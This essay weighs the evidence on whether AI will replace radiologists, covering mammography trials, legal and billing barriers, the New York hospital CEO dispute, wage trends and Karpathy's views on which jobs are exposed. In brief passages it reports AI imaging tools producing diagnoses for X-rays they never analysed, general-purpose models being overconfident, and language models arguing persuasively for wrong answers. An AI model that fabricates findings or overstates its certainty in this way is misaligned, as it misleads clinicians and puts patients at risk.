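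Another comparison is less favorable to AI and may better reflect daily work. In a 2025 evaluation by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, which Mall and colleagues cite, doctors and other participants judged 65.4 percent of draft reports from an earlier Harrison.ai model clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6 percent of reports written by radiologists.

### Mammography software then and now

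CAD, the older mammography software, had also done well in tests before it disappointed in clinics. Mousa's essay also cites research comparing it with a second human reader. CAD did not raise the cancer detection rate, but it increased the number of women called back for more tests by 10 percent. A second reader found more cancers and slightly reduced callbacks.

A study cited in one of Mousa's footnotes compared how 27 mammogram readers performed on a standard test set and on real patients, and found almost no relationship between the two. If that holds for other scans, the fact that a newer model beat 23 of 26 radiologists in a reading test is weak evidence that it would beat them at work.

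Mousa's essay includes no trial of mammography AI from the deep learning era, and the best one now favors using AI, contrary to the evidence in her essay. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, by Gommers and colleagues, reported the trial's full results in The Lancet in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to screening by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, without raising more false alarms. Interim results had shown a 44 percent cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the medical news site ecancer.

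The trial is less clear about whether women were better off. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12 percent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might therefore have been slow-growing ones that would never have caused harm.

The workload result may not carry over to the US, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, because the saving came largely from needing a second radiologist less often. If the number of readings fell by 44 percent from two per mammogram, about 1.1 remained, which is still slightly more than in the US.

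The history of CAD is now a poor guide to whether AI can help radiologists find breast cancer in practice. The older software looked for features its designers had specified, and its failure doesn't show that software which learns from examples will fail too. The Swedish trial gives little support to the case for general-purpose models, though, because it used AI built specifically for mammograms, the kind of narrow model the reader expected to fall behind, and radiologists stayed involved throughout.

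Mousa's worry about doctors deferring to software holds up better today than her evidence on accuracy. The mammography developer who commented at Works in Progress disputed it for CAD, saying that radiologists "basically ignored" the marks. But biopsies rose in the clinics that adopted CAD, so at least some radiologists must have acted on them. Deference may also be a bigger problem with language models, because they can generate arguments for a wrong answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a Korean study of ten readers and 100 chest imaging cases, in which the researchers concluded that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but incorrect explanations.

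### From better reading to fewer radiologists

RADAR's results allow a rough estimate of how better reading would affect jobs while doctors still sign the reports. 澎湃新闻 reports that radiologists using RADAR detected about 10 percent more of the disease present and spent 30.7 percent less time on each scan. Suppose AI saved that much time on every kind of scan and all other work grew in proportion to the number of scans. A radiologist who spends 36.4 percent of the day reading, as in the Vancouver study Mousa cites, could then handle about 13 percent more scans (1 ÷ (1 − 0.364 × 0.307) ≈ 1.13). One who reads for 70 percent of the day could handle about 27 percent more.

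Agrawal and colleagues cite estimates that demand for imaging grows by 5 to 7 percent a year. At that pace, demand would absorb the first increase in about two years and the second in four or five. An assistive tool as good as RADAR could therefore slow hiring, particularly in jobs that mostly involve reading scans, but would probably not cause mass layoffs by itself.

Hospitals might not use all the time that AI saves. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the Zhejiang hospital, told 新智元 that doctors there were eager to have the model installed. But Xiao worried that junior doctors who wrote senior-level reports with AI would drop back to junior level without it. Xiao wants doctors to read each scan before the AI checks their reading, and then work out the reasons for any differences. That would keep the gain in accuracy but lose much of the gain in speed.

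Xiao's concern has some support from another specialty. In a Polish study that The Decoder describes, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of procedures when they worked without it, down from 28.4 percent. If the same happened in radiology, Mousa's default of a doctor working with a machine would become less stable, because the doctor's check would become less useful each year.

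Of the hurdles Mousa lists to AI replacing radiologists outright, patient counselling is the weakest. Radiologists do little of it, and a patient who commented at Works in Progress after years of annual lung scans said that no radiologist had ever spoken to them. Malpractice risk and regulatory approval are stronger obstacles, but they depend partly on how good the models are. Mousa herself writes in Works in Progress that "stronger evidence and improved performance" could eventually satisfy the FDA's requirements for autonomous software.

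The overconfidence of general-purpose models is a serious obstacle because autonomous software must refuse any scan it can't read reliably. The Decoder reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at identifying cases to hand to a human, though it was not the most accurate model. A model like that, which is somewhat less accurate but reliably passes on the cases it is unsure of, may have a better chance of approval for autonomous use than the most accurate model.

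## Whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Mousa's essay interested people outside medicine because she drew a lesson from radiology for other work. In Works in Progress she calls it "a field optimized for human replacement", and says it should be the "canary in the coal mine" if the most extreme predictions about AI and employment are true. Her inference has four steps:

1. Radiology looked unusually easy to automate, because it has digital inputs, a lot of pattern recognition and clear benchmarks.
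2. Models beat radiologists on some of those benchmarks years ago, yet jobs and pay kept growing.
3. This happened because radiologists' tasks are varied, the stakes are high and demand for scans is elastic.
4. Many of the more sophisticated knowledge jobs share these features, so AI should at first create more human work in them too.

There is some support for the claim that radiology is technically easy to automate. In the CNN article that GRASP Lab reposted, a radiology expert said that nearly every X-ray, CT and MRI in the US is available in digital form. But the law can make it hard to automate a job even when the technology is ready. If radiologists kept their jobs because of the law, AI might replace people sooner in a job that is technically harder to automate but has no such protection.

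Mousa contrasts radiology with content moderation, where machines make nearly all the decisions at Facebook and Instagram, but the two jobs differ in several ways that could explain this. Judging a post is a narrower task than a radiologist's job, and mistakes usually do less harm. Moderators also don't need a medical licence, and platforms don't need FDA clearance for their software, so legal rules could explain the contrast equally well.

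Mousa's figures for moderation also count decisions rather than jobs. If the share of Facebook's decisions made by people has fallen from 100 percent to 6 percent, they would still have as much work as before provided the total has grown about 17-fold (1 ÷ 0.06 ≈ 17). She doesn't say how many moderators the companies employ.

### The legal objection

In *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* (2025), Ben West made the most direct case that the law sets radiology apart. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in December in response to a New York Times article, not to Mousa's essay. The article had called the predicted extinction of radiologists "a telling case study" for claims that AI will soon surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

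West disagrees because patients can't legally use AI in place of a radiologist, medical providers aren't allowed to bill for an AI radiologist, and malpractice insurance doesn't cover one. He argues that workers with such protections have reasonable job security, because customers can't legally hire a substitute, a competitor who took the legal risk would still have to pay the original worker, and whoever replaced that worker would probably be sued.

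He does accept some lessons from Hinton's forecast, which he regards as more of an offhand remark or a hope. He thinks such remarks make poor economic forecasts, and that forecasters should remember that workers provide things tests of AI don't measure, including "regulatory capture". But he sees no reason to dismiss research claiming that AI has already lowered wages elsewhere, or more carefully argued predictions that it will.

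To check his first claim, West asked GPT 5.1 to choose ten AI radiology products at random and record whether patients could legally use them. He verified each answer himself and found that patients could not legally use any of the ten. Only one product had a CPT code, which American providers use to bill for services, and they could bill under it only in combination with human labour.

Ten products is a small sample, and language models are not good at choosing at random. Even with a random sample, zero out of ten would be plausible if patients could use as many as a quarter of all products (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). One of the ten, Caption Guidance, helps ultrasound technicians and isn't meant for radiologists. West is probably still right about the market, since companies sell these tools mainly to hospitals.

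The sample is weaker evidence of whether regulators would allow a product that could replace a radiologist. For such products, Mousa describes a route that IDx-DR has already taken in eye care. Much of the prohibition West found therefore comes from the FDA's terms for authorizing particular products, rather than from a general ban on machines reading medical images.

His evidence on billing is also weaker than his claim. A provider earns nothing extra by using a product that has no billing code, which gives it little incentive to buy the product but is not a ban on billing. Payment rules can also favour software. Mousa notes that Medicare once paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used CAD. But that money still went to a doctor who read the scan.

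In a footnote, West calls Mousa's essay helpful but thinks it is "underselling the regulatory barriers". This is only partly fair, because Mousa explains the FDA's stricter standard for autonomous tools and quotes insurers' exclusions at length. She also writes that without malpractice coverage "hospitals cannot afford to let algorithms sign reports", which is about as strong as West's own point on insurance. The criticism is fairer on billing, which Mousa mentions only in passing as one of the norms to which a hospital would need an exception.

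The criticism applies better to her conclusion, where she generalizes from varied tasks, high stakes and elastic demand without asking whether other jobs have similar legal protection. Some high-stakes work doesn't. For example, a software fault can cost a company millions, but writing the code doesn't require a licence.

### Whether the law reflects what AI can do

The commenter titotal, replying to West's post, thought West had asked about the wrong buyer. Titotal argued that patients will still go to a hospital for their scans, and that the realistic threat to radiologists is the hospital having other staff take the scan and then paying an AI company to read it.

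West replied that the deciding factor is whether the user has a licence. The FDA's authorization for ContaCT, a stroke product in his sample, limits use to neurovascular specialists and "users with similar training". West wasn't sure whether the latter group might include a radiology technician, but he believed a technician couldn't make the diagnosis and doubted that a business would accept the malpractice risk.

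titotal also suggested that some uses may be illegal because the tools don't work well enough. If so, the legal barrier is partly a consequence of weak technology, and radiology does count as evidence against rapid automation. West agreed that the products are probably not more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, which businesses can't provide until a licensed optometrist has examined the customer. He considered this a very high bar, and added that device authorization depends on many factors largely unrelated to safety, since anyone can buy cigarettes over the counter.

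The cigarette comparison doesn't work well because nobody sells cigarettes as a medical device. The rules on eyeglasses are a better example of how a rule can stay in place even when a product is plainly safe.

For autonomous radiology software, the legal and technical explanations overlap, because an overconfident model would fail the FDA's requirements for technical reasons. Liability might remain an obstacle even for a model that passed. West doubts that a jury today would sympathize with a hospital that replaced its radiologists with an AI that then made a mistake.

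Another commenter on his post, NickLaing, expected doctors to resist automation and argued that it often needs the full consent of the people whose jobs it would take. A reader at Works in Progress predicted that doctors' unions and professional groups would be the main constraint. Unlike Mousa, this reader thought software could and should do most of a general radiologist's tasks. If these commenters are right, radiology is a guide mainly to other professions that are organized well enough to resist.

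### A hospital executive's challenge

A dispute in New York in spring 2026 partly tests the legal explanation. Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US. On 25 March he told a panel hosted by Crain's New York Business that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulatory challenge. According to the Radiology Business article *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, radiologists have become more expensive as demand for imaging rises.

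His proposal was narrower than the quotation suggests. He wanted AI to do first reads of mammograms and X-rays and expected "major savings", according to *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*. He also raised the idea of pressing New York state regulators to let AI read images without a radiologist, as summarized in The Gentle Light's *CEO of largest public hospital system says he may replace radiologists*.

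If West is right, hospital executives should want to use AI this way and should name regulation as the obstacle, as Katz did. But radiologists disputed that the technology was ready. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health services, called the suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful in an April talk covered by AuntMinnie. Other radiologists called it "dangerous" and "naive". Stanford research has also shown that AI imaging tools can produce diagnoses for X-rays they never analysed.

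Doctors Council (2026), which represents physicians in Katz's hospitals, urged management to "value healers over algorithms". Its members supported technology that strengthens doctors' judgement but not technology that replaces it. Their position is some evidence for NickLaing's prediction of professional resistance, although doctors would also object if they thought the proposal was unsafe.

Rishi Seth wrote the most detailed rebuttal, *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. Seth is a radiologist and an executive at Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists and so benefits if they keep their jobs. Seth argues that AI can't yet weigh a finding against a patient's history and earlier scans, and that it falls short even at detection because most tools look for a single finding.

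Seth also argues that radiologists' salaries make up less than one percent of hospital operating costs, so replacing them would save little. But one percent of a $10 billion budget is $100 million a year, which an executive might reasonably call major savings.

Much of the rest of Seth's case is about liability. Vendors disclaim responsibility for diagnoses, so if a hospital removed the radiologist, it would be unclear whether the hospital, the doctor who ordered the scan or the vendor was responsible for a mistake. Seth thinks AI will very probably become able to read scans on its own, but that hospitals will still need clear regulation and a system of accountability when it does. Seth therefore gives West's barriers a large role, despite denying that AI is ready.

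David Lubarsky, another hospital executive on the panel, later complained that people had misrepresented his position. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a company blog post, quotes his clarification that AI correctly reads an "essentially negative scan" in low-risk patients 99.97 percent of the time. That figure doesn't show how many cancers the AI misses. Software that called every scan negative would get 100 percent of the negative scans right. Before letting AI clear scans alone, a hospital would need to know what share of the cleared scans were actually abnormal.

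The dispute therefore supports West's claim that regulation blocks something at least one large buyer wants. It can't show that regulation is the only obstacle, because nobody has tested what would happen if regulators allowed what Katz wants. Regulators could run a better test by letting AI clear low-risk mammograms alone in some hospitals and counting the cancers it missed.

### What pay can show

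West also argues that because the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, demand for them could fall without any of them losing their jobs. Hospitals with many vacancies would just have fewer unfilled posts. He would expect a fall in demand to show up in pay instead, which makes pay a better signal of demand than the number of radiologists employed.

Mousa reports that radiologists' pay rose 48 percent from 2015 to 2025, without adjusting for inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 36 percent in that time, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so radiologists' real pay rose by about 9 percent (1.48 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 1.09), or less than 1 percent a year. Average hourly earnings across the American private sector rose by roughly 45 percent before inflation, so radiologists' pay grew only slightly faster than other workers' pay.

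This is still evidence against a collapse in demand, which should have reduced real pay, but much weaker evidence that AI has made radiologists more valuable. Fortune's newer figures suggest the market has tightened recently, but its average for 2025 is well above Mousa's, so the two series aren't directly comparable.

Other causes could explain the rise in pay. A physician who commented at Works in Progress blamed high radiology salaries on unnecessary scans, and cited an unnamed study in which physician assistants ordered ten times as many CT scans in primary care as doctors did. Seth mentions burnout and departures from the profession, which would raise pay by reducing supply, and declining reimbursement, which would lower pay and hide some of the growth in demand.

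In an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that rising pay may not mean radiologists are safe from replacement by AI. He compared them to the safety drivers in early Waymo robotaxis. If AI did 99 percent of a job and the last 1 percent needed years of training, the few people able to do that part would be a bottleneck. Their wages could rise steeply, then collapse once AI learned to do it too.

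Patel said he was speculating, and Karpathy didn't think this was happening in radiology. The limited use of AI in radiology supports Karpathy. Patel's idea does show why rising salaries are a poor guide to long-term employment. A radiologist who did only 1 percent of the work on each scan could handle 100 times as many. Most radiologists would then lose their jobs unless demand grew as much, even if those who remained earned more.

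### Which jobs may be more exposed

Karpathy shared Mousa's essay but drew a narrower lesson from it than she did. In his post of 25 September 2025, he expected AI to arrive first as a tool, with people moving towards monitoring and supervision. He thought jobs made up of short, rote, independent, closed and forgiving tasks would change sooner, according to Blockchain.News' *Karpathy* (2025). A radiologist's work fits this description poorly because reading a scan often depends on the patient's history and mistakes can be fatal.

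He was more direct in the interview with Patel, where he called radiology "not a good example" because the profession is messy and complicated. He would rather watch call centres, where an employee might talk to a customer for ten minutes, change some database entries and repeat this with the next caller. The work is entirely digital and needs little context beyond the customer and the database.

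Even in call centers, Karpathy expected only partial automation at first. AI might handle 80 percent of the volume and pass the remaining 20 percent to people, who would also supervise teams of five AIs. This could still eliminate many jobs because, leaving aside supervision, the number of calls would have to grow fivefold to keep everyone employed. He also advised waiting a year or two before drawing conclusions, because companies might find they had gone too far and rehire people.

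Software developers are a better test of whether radiology's lesson depends on legal protection. By Mousa's reasoning, AI should at first give them more work, because their tasks are varied and demand for software may well be elastic. A reader of Understanding AI's reprint of the Works in Progress essay accepted the Jevons paradox as a general guide to AI's effect on jobs, but thought regulation and reimbursement explained much more about radiology. The reader concluded that people without those protections, such as software developers, should expect a different outcome.

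In the interview, Karpathy called coding the "perfect first thing" for AI. Code is text, and programmers already had tools that show exactly what an AI has changed. Patel added that the revenue AI companies earned from selling other businesses access to their models came overwhelmingly from coding, while consultants and accountants didn't seem to be getting large productivity gains. Like programmers, consultants generally don't need a licence, so a lack of legal protection can't by itself explain why AI reached programmers first.

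A month later Karpathy proposed verifiability as the best predictor of what AI can learn, in a post that Simon Willison (2025) quoted. AI can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and get a score for each one. Code often meets these conditions, because a computer can run it and test the result. Reading archived scans with known diagnoses meets them fairly well, but advising a surgeon about an ambiguous scan does not. That difference would explain how models could do well on radiology benchmarks without being able to do the whole job.

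In March 2026 Karpathy used AI to score American occupations from 0 to 10 for their exposure to AI and automation. *An OpenAI cofounder ‘vibe coded’ an analysis* (Ma, 2026) reports that software developers scored 9, compared with a weighted average of 4.9 across all jobs. The newsletter Ninzaverse reports that Karpathy later deleted the list because people had misinterpreted it. High exposure doesn't necessarily mean that employment will fall, because AI could also make each developer more productive and increase demand for software.

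In June 2025, three months before Mousa's essay, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan questioned the method behind many of these comparisons. In a remark that Willison quoted, he noted that radiologists had embraced AI and their numbers were still growing, even though, as far as he could tell, nobody had identified a task at which radiologists beat AI. He suggested that the standard economic model of jobs as bundles of tasks might be incomplete.

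His premise was too strong, since radiologists still outscored general-purpose models on difficult cases in tests published later that year. But his doubt doesn't depend on that premise. He asked readers whether they could split their own job into well-defined tasks and automate the whole job by automating each task. He suspected that most would say no, although they find the idea plausible for jobs they know less well.

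This is a problem for Mousa as well as for people who predict mass unemployment. Her third explanation treats reading scans as one task among several, as do estimates of how many radiologists AI could replace. If part of a radiologist's value lies in connecting the tasks, the share of time spent on each is a poor guide to what AI can replace. The same caution applies to Karpathy's call-centre example, because he told Patel he had no first-hand access to what was happening there.
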